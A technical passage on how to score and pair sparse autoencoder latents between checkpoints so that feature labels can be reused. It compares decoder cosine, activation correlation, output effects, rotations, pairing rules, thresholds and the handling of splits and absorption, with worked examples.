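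The sums must include tokens on which only one of the latents is active. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares activations across different language models, keeps these tokens because they are real disagreements. Suppose a broad latent is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of those tokens, always with equal strength. They agree perfectly on the 100 shared tokens, but $\rho$ over all tokens is only 0.32.

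Neither version depends on the overall size of the activations, so two latents still score 1 if one responds twice as strongly as the other on every token, which is what we want for labels. The decoder vectors don't affect the score either, so two latents can score 1 while adding completely different vectors to the reconstruction.

### Comparing effects on the output

The most demanding comparison is between the effects of the two latents on the model's output. Let $F$ stand for all the layers after the SAE, ending in the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. Removing latent $i$ on token $s$ changes the output by

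$$e_i(s) = F(x_s - z_i(s)\,v_i) - F(x_s),$$

where $v_i$ has length 1. The similarity of the two effects is then

$$\frac{\sum_s e_i(s)\cdot e'_j(s)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \lVert e_i(s)\rVert^2\,\sum_s \lVert e'_j(s)\rVert^2}}.$$

Suvorikova and colleagues show how this relates to the other scores in a simplified case. If the effects are small and the later layers respond to every token through the same linear map $J$, the output similarity equals

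$$\rho\cdot\cos(Jv_i,\,Jv'_j).$$

In this case the output similarity cannot exceed $\rho$, so two latents that are never active together score 0 even if they push the model toward the same next token. The decoder vectors affect the output only through the later layers, which can drastically change the angle between them. For example, if $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, decoder vectors along $p + 0.1q$ and $p - 0.1q$ have a cosine of 0.98. But if the later layers do not respond to $p$, only $0.1q$ and $-0.1q$ affect the output, and they do so in opposite ways.

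An old label can still be correct when output similarity is low. For example, a latent might respond to Arabic script at both checkpoints while later layers learn to make better use of it. Its effect on the output would change, but its label would still fit.

The scores also differ in cost. The following estimates are for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, with 32 latents active per token:

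| Score | Inputs | Work for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Decoder matrices | About 800 billion multiplications |
| Encoder cosine | Encoder matrices | About 800 billion multiplications |
| Activation correlation | Text, the model and both SAEs | About 1,000 products per token, or 1 billion for a million tokens, plus running the model |
| Effect on the output | Text, both SAEs and the later layers | A separate run of the later layers for each of the 65,536 latents |

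A modern graphics processor computes all the cosines in seconds. The correlations take even less arithmetic, because only latents that are active on the same token contribute. Most of their compute goes to running the model, which anyone who plans to label the latents will have to do anyway. The output comparison is practical only for a shortlist of pairs that already score well on a measure that needs less compute.

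### Why decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree but usually don't

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two small examples that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other at all, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly.

In one example, every activation vector has the form $x = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and $z$ is positive. Two latents both have the decoder vector $g$. The first has activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, the second has activation $z$ when $z$ is above 2, and each is otherwise inactive. On every token, exactly one of them is active and contributes $zg$, so the reconstruction is perfect. The decoder cosine is 1, but the latents are never active together and $\rho$ is 0.

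In the other example, $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Two latents have $g_1$ and $g_2$ as their decoder vectors, and both have activation $z$ on every token. Together they again reconstruct $x$ perfectly. Their $\rho$ is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0.

Suppose two dictionaries each contained both latents from one of these examples. Decoder cosine could not distinguish the right partner from the wrong one if the two latents shared the direction $g$, and activation similarity could not do so if they were always active together.

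Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine closely tracked activation similarity (R² = 0.87, or a correlation of about 0.93). One pair with a cosine of 0.99 was strongly active on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens. They used decoder cosine for the rest of their work because of this agreement and because it takes less compute.

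These results are compatible, because the proof concerns what is possible and the GPT-2 results show what training tends to produce. Training discourages both constructed examples. Two latents that are always active together could be replaced by a single latent along $g_1 + g_2$, which would reduce the sparsity penalty from $2z$ to $\sqrt{2}\,z$ and use one active latent instead of two in a TopK SAE. Splitting one direction by size doesn't increase the sparsity penalty, but a standard ReLU encoder can't do it, because its activation along a single direction can't rise until $z$ reaches 2 and then drop to zero. More generally, training favors activating a latent where its decoder vector improves the reconstruction. If two dictionaries trained on the same activations contain nearly the same decoder vector, it will usually improve the reconstruction on the same tokens.

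Leask and colleagues measured this agreement only above a cosine of 0.5, in two fairly narrow dictionaries. Wider dictionaries contain more specialized latents, and a broad latent and a narrow one can have almost the same decoder vector while being active on very different numbers of tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) provides some support from CLIP, a model of images and text. It reports the same ranking of methods by consistency whether latents are paired by decoder cosine or by their activations. That result is about whole dictionaries, so individual pairs could still differ. The MCC in that paper is an average activation correlation, so it is not comparable with the PW-MCC of Song and colleagues.

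Both dictionaries in these comparisons also came from the same model. A decoder cosine between two checkpoints is harder to interpret.

### When the activation space has moved

Decoder vectors are directions in a model's activation space, and training can change what a direction in that space means. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation vector at one layer is rotated by the same rotation $R$, and the later layers change to undo it exactly, so the model's output stays the same on every text. A new SAE could have the same latents with the same activations, but their decoder vectors would be $Rv_i$ instead of $v_i$. If $R$ turned every vector by 60 degrees, the cosine between each latent's old and new decoder vectors would be 0.5, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject every correct match. Real models don't change this neatly, but changes in the activation space can also lower their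 decoder cosines.

Activation correlation avoids this problem. Both checkpoints read the same text, so token $s$ is the same for both. The formula compares only activations, so the vectors need not share a space. This matters most early in training. Stecher and colleagues found that the activation patterns of their most persistent latents settled well before the decoder vectors did. Output similarity also works across checkpoints if each latent's effect is computed through its own model, because both models assign logits to the same vocabulary. But the later layers have changed too, so a low score might be due to those changes.

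Activation correlation has the disadvantage of depending on the text used to compute it. Using a measure based on activation similarity, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the same five SAEs of a very small language model disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The effect is small, and in three larger models they could not establish a difference with ten seeds. But a sample without program code would be useless for comparing latents that respond to code.

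Rare latents are a more serious problem. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will appear about twice, and there is a 14% chance that it won't appear at all. If it appears exactly once, any latent in the other dictionary that is active only on that token will have a correlation of 1 with it. Since the matching procedure searches thousands of candidates for the best score, it will tend to find such coincidences. *SharedSAE* requires at least 10 active tokens for each latent in one such comparison, which prevents the worst cases but still allows imprecise estimates. If two latents really share 80% of their tokens, an estimate from 10 independent tokens has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 tokens. Tokens from one document are usually related, so the real uncertainty is larger. Resampling whole documents gives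 a more realistic estimate of it, but in one of Suvorikova and colleagues' simulations, a few rare, influential documents still made 95% confidence intervals much too narrow.

Stecher and colleagues were stricter and considered only latents active on at least 0.5% of their 20,000 tokens, which is 100 tokens. This makes the correlations more reliable but leaves out most of the dictionary. Their SAEs for Pythia-160M have 49,152 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, so the average latent is active on 0.065% of tokens. At most 6,400 latents, or 13%, can meet this threshold. Their lineages therefore omit the rare latents, where a new hazard might first appear.

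The remedy is to use more text. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 will be active about 100 times in 10 million tokens, the amount Paulo and colleagues collected for labeling. The same activations can be used for both labeling and scoring similarity.

### Fitting a map between the two spaces

The other remedy is to estimate how the activation space has moved and correct the decoder vectors for it. The simplest correction is a rotation, fitted to activations from both checkpoints on the same tokens. The rows of the matrices $X$ and $X'$ are the two checkpoints' activations, with each checkpoint's mean subtracted. The correction is the orthogonal matrix $R$, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, that minimizes $\lVert XR - X'\rVert$. Finding $R$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has the exact solution $R = UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is a singular value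 decomposition of $X^{\top}X'$. The corrected decoder cosine is the cosine similarity between $R^{\top}v_i$ and $v'_j$.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE from the earlier checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the later one, which is worse than guessing the average activation every time. With the rotation, the explained variance rose to 0.73, compared with 0.907 on the SAE's own checkpoint. So much of the change between the checkpoints was a rotation of the whole space. McCann acknowledges that the test covers only one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

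The size of that rotation gives an idea of what it does to decoder cosines. McCann reports a distance of $\lVert R - I\rVert = 16.81$ from the identity matrix $I$, in a space of $d = 512$ dimensions. For any orthogonal matrix, $\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The average cosine between a random direction and its rotated version is

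$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(R)}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R-I\rVert^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72.$$

This figure is almost exactly the usual threshold of 0.7, so without correcting the cosines, many latents could fail to match between these checkpoints even if every feature had survived unchanged. The figure is only a rough guide, because decoder vectors are not random directions.

Another of McCann's results shows that decoder cosines can be high for reasons other than shared features. SAEs for separately trained Pythia-70M models had average decoder cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, even though the fitted rotations between the models looked completely random. A random rotation would make the decoder vectors of shared features nearly perpendicular. The SAEs trained on only about 65,000 tokens, so they may have stayed close to the same starting weights, as in Yang's experiment.

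An affine map, $x' \approx Mx + m$, is more flexible because $M can also stretch, shrink and mix directions. A decoder vector $v$ then becomes $Mv$, but an encoder row $w$ must become $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$ so that its dot product with $Mx$ is still $w\cdot x$. For a rotation, the two corrections are the same. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between models of different sizes. They trained one map in each direction, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other, and used both to transfer whole SAEs. The transferred SAEs reconstructed activations worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because the smaller model had fewer dimensions, a problem that does not arise between checkpoints of one model.

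A flexible map can hide a change that a reviewer should see. In the "firm" example, suppose that every use of the word produces the same vector $u$ at the earlier checkpoint. At the later one, the 90% of uses that refer to companies produce $g_1$, and the others produce a perpendicular vector $g_2$ of the same length. The map with the smallest squared error sends $u$ to $0.9g_1 + 0.1g_2$, which has a cosine of 0.99 with $g_1$. The old label "the word *firm*" would then pass to the new company latent with an almost perfect score. Activation similarity would also be high, at about 0.95, so a reviewer could find the problem only by checking the tokens on which the two latents disagree.

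A rotation preserves every angle, so it cannot merge directions in this way. But it may restore good reconstruction without aligning individual latents. Across separately trained Pythia models, McCann's rotations raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. Yet when the same SAE ran on both models after rotation, the correlation between a latent's activations on the two models averaged only 0.25 to 0.44.

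In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected image classifiers to models trained on entirely different tasks, and even to clustered random noise, and the combination still performed the task. They measured only task performance, and a map that has to reproduce the actual activations has less freedom. Still, a successful fit is poor evidence that two models represent the same information.

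For checkpoints of one model, a rotation is therefore the better starting point. It should be fitted on text that isn't used for scoring, because a rotation matrix for 768 dimensions has about 590,000 entries and can overfit. It helps to report the match rate with and without the rotation. If a pair has a high activation correlation and a low raw cosine that rises after the rotation, the space has probably moved between checkpoints. If the cosine after rotation is high but the activations correlate poorly, one latent may fire on a broader range of text than the other, or the rotation may be misleading. The same-checkpoint baseline needs no rotation, because its two dictionaries already share a space.

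### Combining the scores into one error

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* combines direction, activation pattern and strength in a single number, the layer error. It measures how badly one latent would serve as a replacement for the other in the reconstruction. With decoder vectors of length 1, latent $i$ contributes $z_i(s)v_i$ on token $s$, and latent $j$ contributes $z'_j(s)v'_j$. The layer error is the squared difference between these contributions, relative to the size of the original:

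$$E = \frac{\sum_s \lVert z'_j(s)v'_j - z_i(s)v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert z_i(s)v_i\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that $v_i\cdot v'_j = c$, gives

$$E = \frac{\sum_s z_i(s)^2 + \sum_s z'_j(s)^2 - 2c\sum_s z_i(s)z'_j(s)}{\sum_s z_i(s)^2}.$$

Now let $r = \sqrt{\sum_s z'_j(s)^2 / \sum_s z_i(s)^2}$, the overall strength of the second latent relative to the first. The last sum divided by the denominator is then $r\rho$, with $\rho$ the uncentered activation similarity, so

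$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

The paper accepts a pair if $E$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference is at most half as large as the original contribution. Scores that look good separately can fail this test together:

| Relative strength $r$ | Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation similarity $\rho$ | Layer error $E$ | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 + 1 − 1.62 = 0.38 | No |
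| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 + 1 − 1.805 = 0.195 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25 | Yes, just |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | No |

The last two rows describe the same pair of latents with their roles exchanged, so the error depends on which one counts as the original. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. No pair with $c\rho$ below about 0.87 can pass, whatever the value of $r$. A decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51 even if the activations agree perfectly, so the usual threshold for a match is far too loose to show that one latent could replace another.

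In vision models, the layer error was better than a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines at predicting whether two latents would have nearly the same effect on the output. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosine rule.

When comparing latents between checkpoints, the cosine $c$ should come from aligned spaces. If activations have grown overall, $r$ will change unless they are first rescaled to a standard size. Setting $c$ to 1 leaves direction out of the formula. On a second set of images, this version was wrong for 33 to 54 pairs per setting, compared with 27 to 42 for the full formula, so including direction helped, but not very much.

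The layer error is stricter than label reuse requires, since a latent that has doubled in strength can have an error of 1 and still fit its old label. Activation correlation is closer to what a label describes, so it is the better main score for latents that are active on enough tokens. It is unreliable for rare latents, where an aligned decoder cosine can help rule out coincidental matches.

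## Pairing latents, including splits and merges

Scoring every old latent against every new one produces a table of similarities, with a row for each old latent and a column for each new one. A pairing rule turns this table into matches. Nearly any rule will find the match when a latent has only one plausible partner, but when several latents resemble one another, the choice of rule can determine which label a new latent gets.

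### Three pairing rules on the same table

Suppose the old latents A1, A2 and A3 have labels and the new latents B1, B2 and B3 do not. The threshold is 0.7, and the similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The nearest-neighbor rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so the result depends on which dictionary the search starts from. A search from the old latents pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, while a search from the new latents pairs both B1 and B2 with A1. To reuse labels, the search should start from the new latents, since those need labels. B1 and B2 would then both get A1's label. B3's nearest neighbor is A3, but their similarity of 0.40 is too low for B3 to get A3's label.

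The mutual nearest-neighbor rule accepts a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbor. A1 and B1 pass, but B2 goes to a reviewer even though its similarity to A1 is well above the threshold.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 1.60. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.05, the highest of the six possible totals. The algorithm doesn't pair A1 with B1, even though they are the most similar pair in the table, because B1 is the only good match for A2.

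| Rule | Matches at 0.7 | Label for B1 | Label for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, from the new latents | A1–B1, A1–B2 | A1's | A1's |
| Mutual nearest neighbor | A1–B1 | A1's | None |
| Hungarian algorithm | A2–B1, A1–B2 | A2's | A1's |

The similarities alone don't determine which result is right. The nearest-neighbor result is the most accurate if B1 and B2 are two halves of A1, but the Hungarian result may be better if A1 and A2 have both survived with small changes. For dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint, allowing latents to share a partner barely changed the match rate, so such conflicts probably affect a minority of latents.

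Stecher and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm for their lineages and discarded pairs with an activation correlation below 0.5. Applying the threshold only after matching can lose acceptable matches. Suppose A1 and B1 have a similarity of 0.72, A2 and B2 have 0.50, and the crossed pairs (A1 with B2 and A2 with B1) have 0.65 each. The algorithm chooses the crossed pairs because their similarities total 1.30, compared with 1.22 for the other two. With a threshold of 0.7, both crossed pairs are then discarded, and the only acceptable match, A1 with B1, is lost. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm prevents this.

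A match is more trustworthy when the best candidate leads the second best by a wide margin. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) proves a simple version of this for its own distance between latents. If every estimated distance is off by at most $\epsilon$, a nearest neighbor that leads by more than $2\epsilon$ is the true nearest neighbor. The same argument works for similarities. For B2, A1 leads by 0.50. For B1, A1 leads A2 by only 0.05, and an activation similarity estimated from 100 active tokens can easily be off by 0.04. The lead is less than twice that error, so more text might reverse the order.

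Pairing the encoder rows and the decoder vectors separately, as Paulo and Belrose do, can also expose ambiguous cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that under idealized assumptions both pairings become correct as the training data grows, if a clear margin separates distinct features. In real dictionaries, the two pairings can disagree. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares a public dictionary for Gemma with a domain-specific one and finds that most latents with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, but a smaller group had different partners in the two pairings.

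The safest way to reuse labels is to accept a pair automatically only if the two latents are mutual nearest neighbors, pass the threshold and have a clear lead over the next-best match. A reviewer can check the remaining latents with above-threshold similarities in groups. Leask and colleagues form such groups to swap latents between dictionaries of different sizes. They connect any two latents from different dictionaries whose decoder cosine exceeds a threshold, and each connected set becomes a group. In the example, A1, A2, B1 and B2 would form one group, and the three rules give different results for these latents.

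### Setting the threshold

Every latent has a best-scoring partner, even if it has no real counterpart. A threshold has to exclude both coincidental matches and matches between related latents that need different labels. Shuffled pairs help with the coincidental matches, and the same-checkpoint control helps with the related latents.

To estimate how high coincidental scores can be, one can cut the text into passages of equal length and shuffle them for one dictionary only. Each latent keeps its own activations, but they no longer line up with the other dictionary's. One then runs the pairing rule exactly as on the real data and records each latent's best score after the full search. The average score of random pairs would be far too low a standard, because the real procedure picks the best of thousands of candidates.

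The share of accepted matches that are pure coincidences is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{latents that pass the threshold after shuffling}}{\text{latents that pass it in the real data}}.$$

If 60 latents pass after shuffling and 12,000 pass in the real data, about 0.5% of the matches are probably coincidences. Rare latents need a separate estimate because they reach high scores by chance much more often. Shuffling text doesn't change decoder cosines, so a comparable test for that score would replace one dictionary's decoder vectors with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance, so that they concentrate in the same parts of the space.

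A shuffled comparison can't show whether a label fits, because two latents can be similar for reasons other than chance and still need different labels, as with a latent for "firm" in every sense and a latent for companies. To test whether labels fit, we can take pairs from the same-checkpoint control in several score ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and check whether the label of one latent fits the other. We then set the threshold at the lowest score above which the error rate is acceptable.

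Showing that the false-match rate is below 2% at the usual 95% confidence level requires checking about 150 pairs and finding no errors. If only 50 pairs are checked and none is a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The result is also likely to be optimistic for successive checkpoints, where a change in the model can make a label wrong in other ways.

Leask and colleagues chose their threshold with a different test, which requires no labels. They took single latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, added each to a dictionary of 768, and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose best decoder cosine was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they contributed something the smaller dictionary lacked. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. One latent for "make sure" had a best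 cosine of about 0.3. On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

One could apply the same test to two SAEs trained on one checkpoint with different seeds. But the test measures whether a latent is redundant, and a redundant latent can still need a narrower label than its partner.

Whatever the method, researchers should set the threshold before they look at the matches between checkpoints. Otherwise they could easily choose, perhaps without meaning to, a value that makes the model look as stable or as changeable as they expected.

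### SAE Match and feature flow

The best-known matching methods compare dictionaries from different layers of one finished model. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs latents one-to-one using only the weights, so it needs no text. They designed it for JumpReLU SAEs, in which latent $i$ is active only when its encoder output exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$.

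Typical activations grow from layer to layer, and the thresholds grow with them. SAE Match therefore folds each threshold into the weights. It divides the encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$ and multiplies the decoder vector by $\theta_i$:

$$w_i \to \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i \to \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad v_i \to \theta_i v_i, \qquad \theta_i \to 1.$$

The reconstruction stays the same, but the length of a decoder vector now reflects the strength at which its latent becomes active. SAE Match then finds the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the folded weights. For decoder vectors that had length 1 before folding, the difference for one pair is

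$$\lVert \theta_i v_i - \theta'_j v'_j\rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j'^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta'_j\,c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine. In a one-to-one pairing, every $\theta_i^2$ and every $\theta_j'^2$ appears exactly once, so only the last term depends on the choice of partners. On the decoder side, SAE Match is therefore the Hungarian problem for decoder cosines, with extra weight for latents that have high thresholds.

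The standard version also uses the encoder weights. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, using only the decoder weights worked about as well, while using only the encoder weights worked poorly.

Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the existing descriptions of matched latents. After layer 10, many pairs had descriptions with the same meaning, but in the first layers almost none did. The researchers attribute the poor early matches mainly to differences in sparsity between dictionaries. The dictionaries for layers 2, 3 and 4 averaged 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token, while those for layers 5 to 24 each averaged between 68 and 83. Choosing dictionaries with more similar sparsity improved the results, which is good evidence for keeping sparsity fixed between checkpoints too.

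Feature flow, described in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), is a simpler method that matches each latent to the one in the previous layer with the highest decoder cosine similarity. Several latents may share a predecessor. The method also makes this comparison with dictionaries for the layer's attention and MLP (a small feed-forward network). A latent that resembles one from the previous layer but none from these components was probably passed on, while a latent that resembles only a component's latent is probably new. Repeating the search backward through the layers links the latents into a graph.

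Laptev and colleagues also compared this rule with one-to-one pairings between layers 14 and 15. Nearest neighbors gave better reconstructions of the later layer. Folding had almost no effect on which latents were paired, except when the pairing used the encoder biases. This conflicts with the original SAE Match results, where folding improved the agreement between descriptions. The two studies used different measures, and folding looks like a minor refinement for choosing pairs.

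Their longest printed example shows how meaning can drift along a chain. It starts at layer 24 with a latent for particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. Going backward, the descriptions mention particle physics fairly consistently as far as layer 7. The link from layer 7 to layer 6 has a cosine of only 0.30 and leads to a latent for dark matter experiments. The chain ends at layer 0 with a latent described as responding to neglect or care in family relationships. Although each link was the best one available, the label from one end does not fit the latent at the other.

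A chain of two links can connect unrelated latents even if both links pass a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the middle latent is active on 200 tokens, the first on 100 of these and the last on the other 100, all at equal strength. Each link has an activation similarity of 0.71, but the first and last latents are never active together.

Cao and colleagues compared direct and chained matching with versions of both methods and with a distance of their own. For each latent, they take the tokens on which it is most active and look up the model's activation vectors for those tokens at a single layer, so that latents from different layers become comparable. The distance between two latents is the effort needed to move one weighted cloud of vectors onto the other. For 100 pairs in each setting, a language model judged whether separately written descriptions of the two latents were similar:

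| Layers compared | Cao and colleagues' distance | Feature flow | SAE Match | Feature flow, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 11.2% |

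Chaining did far worse than direct matching in GPT-2. In Gemma, the difference was small and SAE Match did better with chaining, although both results were poor. The Gemma dictionaries describe MLP outputs, which contain only what each layer adds, so there is less reason for latents to persist from one layer to the next.

### What carries over to checkpoints

The search carries over easily by matching each new latent to its nearest neighbor in the previous checkpoint, and the links form a graph of lineages. The results on chaining suggest also comparing the newest latent directly with the one a person originally labeled before reusing the label. This is easy with activation correlation if the old activations on the same text are still available.

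The reason for trusting decoder vectors across adjacent layers does not apply across checkpoints. Adjacent layers share the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output, so a direction written at one layer is still present at the next unless something removes it. Nothing similar connects two checkpoints, and McCann's rotation shows how far the space can move between them. SAE Match and feature flow would have to correct for this movement, which would require data they otherwise don't need.

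The effect of folding also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE has no learned thresholds to fold. In a BatchTopK SAE with one threshold for all latents, folding multiplies all the decoder vectors by the same number and leaves the decoder pairing unchanged.

Feature flow's causal tests have no equivalent across checkpoints either. Laptev and colleagues could switch off a latent in an earlier layer and see whether the later one became inactive, because both are part of the same model run. Switching off an old checkpoint's latent has no effect on what the new checkpoint computes. Even between layers, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine doesn't show that one latent affects the other.

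No published work seems to have tried either method on pretraining checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint studies that Stecher and colleagues review used joint dictionaries, reused the previous SAE's weights or did not track individual latents. Stecher and colleagues themselves match latents by activations, not weights. Yang applied the Hungarian algorithm to decoder vectors from successive checkpoints, but these were checkpoints of a single SAE being trained on a fixed model. The average cosine was at least 0.984 at every step, and a project that starts each SAE from the previous one's weights might see the same misleadingly close matches.

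Cao and colleagues' distance looks easier to adapt. Both checkpoints can be run on the same tokens, so one could compare a latent from each using the new checkpoint's activation vectors for those tokens, without a rotation. But the distance uses only the tokens on which a latent is most active, which can be misleading.

### When one latent becomes several

In splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. Suvorikova and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which a parent latent has activation $z$ and each child has the same activation on its own part of the text and is inactive elsewhere. All of them have the same decoder vector. Let $m$ be the sum of $z^2$ over all tokens, and $m_i$ the sum over the tokens of child $i$. The activation similarity between the parent and this child is

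$$\rho_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

With two equal children, each has a similarity of 0.71 to the parent, just enough for a threshold of 0.7. The similarity falls to 0.58 with three children and 0.50 with four. With a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity, a four-way split would count as one death and four births, although the new dictionary still contains everything the parent represented. Stecher and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would also narrowly miss this split because they use the centered correlation, which is 0.496 for a parent active on 2% of tokens at constant strength.

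The decoder cosine is 1 for every child, so the result depends on the score as well as the rule:

| Score and rule, threshold 0.7 | Result for a four-way split |
|---|---|
| Activation similarity, any of the three rules | One death, four births |
| Decoder cosine, nearest neighbor from the new latents | Four matches with the same parent |
| Decoder cosine, Hungarian algorithm | One match with an arbitrary child, three births |

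None of these results is a good basis for labeling. Four matches would give all the children the parent's label, which is true of each but doesn't distinguish them. A single match would arbitrarily give the label to only one child.

Unequal splits are easier to miss. If one child takes more than 81% of the parent's squared activation, its similarity to the parent is above 0.90 and it inherits the label without review. The other child's similarity is below 0.44, so it looks new. The inherited label may then be too broad, as in the "firm" example.

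Absorption is harder to detect. Suppose an old dictionary has a general latent for women's names and a specific one for "Mary". In the new dictionary, the general latent is no longer active on "Mary", and the specific latent's decoder vector now includes the general direction as well. In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, if the specific latent absorbs a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's squared activation, the similarities are:

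| | New general latent | New absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Old general latent | $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
| Old specific latent | 0 | 1 |

For $\varphi = 0.1$, the old and new general latents have a similarity of 0.95. They would still pass a threshold of 0.7 if the general latent had lost half of its squared activation. Both old labels would carry over, but "women's names" would now have an unrecorded exception. A search of the new dictionary for text about women would miss every passage that mentions only Mary.

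The number of latents is usually the same at every checkpoint, so if one latent becomes four, the three additional ones must replace others or come from latents that were inactive. Splits can also appear between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, so it is worth counting them in that control before concluding that the model has learned finer distinctions.

### Recording a split with a transport plan

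Optimal transport is a way of moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare whole dictionaries. Each old latent $j$ has a mass $a_j$, its share of the sum of all squared activations in its dictionary, and each new latent $k$ has a mass $b_k$ defined in the same way. The plan $P$ specifies how much mass $P_{jk}$ moves from $j$ to $k$. It minimizes

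$$\sum_{j,k} 2(1-\rho_{jk})\,P_{jk}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j \text{ and } \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k,$$

so that moving mass between similar latents is cheap. In practice, they add a small penalty that spreads the mass slightly and makes the plan unique. Cao and colleagues also use optimal transport, but only to measure the distance between two latents. They then choose the nearest neighbor, so their method doesn't divide a latent among several partners.

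For each pair of latents, a plan gives the share of the old latent's mass that goes to the new one, $P_{jk}/a_j$, and the share of the new latent's mass that comes from the old one, $P_{jk}/b_k$. In the four-way split, 25% of the parent's mass goes to each child, and all of each child's mass comes from the parent. In a merge, the shares are reversed. In the absorption example with $\varphi = 0.1$, 90% of the old general latent's mass goes to the new general latent and 10% to the absorbing one, so the plan shows the missing cases.

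Suvorikova and colleagues give a real example of a pair of latents from two SAEs trained on a very small language model. Both latents respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The second latent must also cover something else, so the first latent's label may be too narrow for it.

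The split result is weaker evidence than it looks because the proof considers only one parent and its children. All the parent's mass then has to go to the children in proportion to their sizes, whatever the similarities are. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for that mass. A transport plan also has to send all the mass somewhere, even from a latent that has disappeared, so we still need a minimum similarity for counting mass as matched. To match a four-way split, that minimum can be no higher than 0.5, which will let in more coincidental matches.

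Computing power may also be an obstacle, since a full plan for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents has more than a billion entries. The largest dictionaries in these experiments had 6,144 latents. All the comparisons were between seeds. The version based on activations should also work between checkpoints, but that has not yet been tested.

A simpler test can find many splits without a transport plan. Stecher and colleagues measure containment, the share of one latent's active tokens on which another is also active. They use it to relate latents in different layers, but it would work equally well between checkpoints run on the same text. In the four-way split, each child's containment in the parent is 100%, although its similarity to the parent is only 0.5. A very broad latent will contain many others by chance, so Stecher and colleagues also require two latents to be active together more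 than twice as often as expected by chance.

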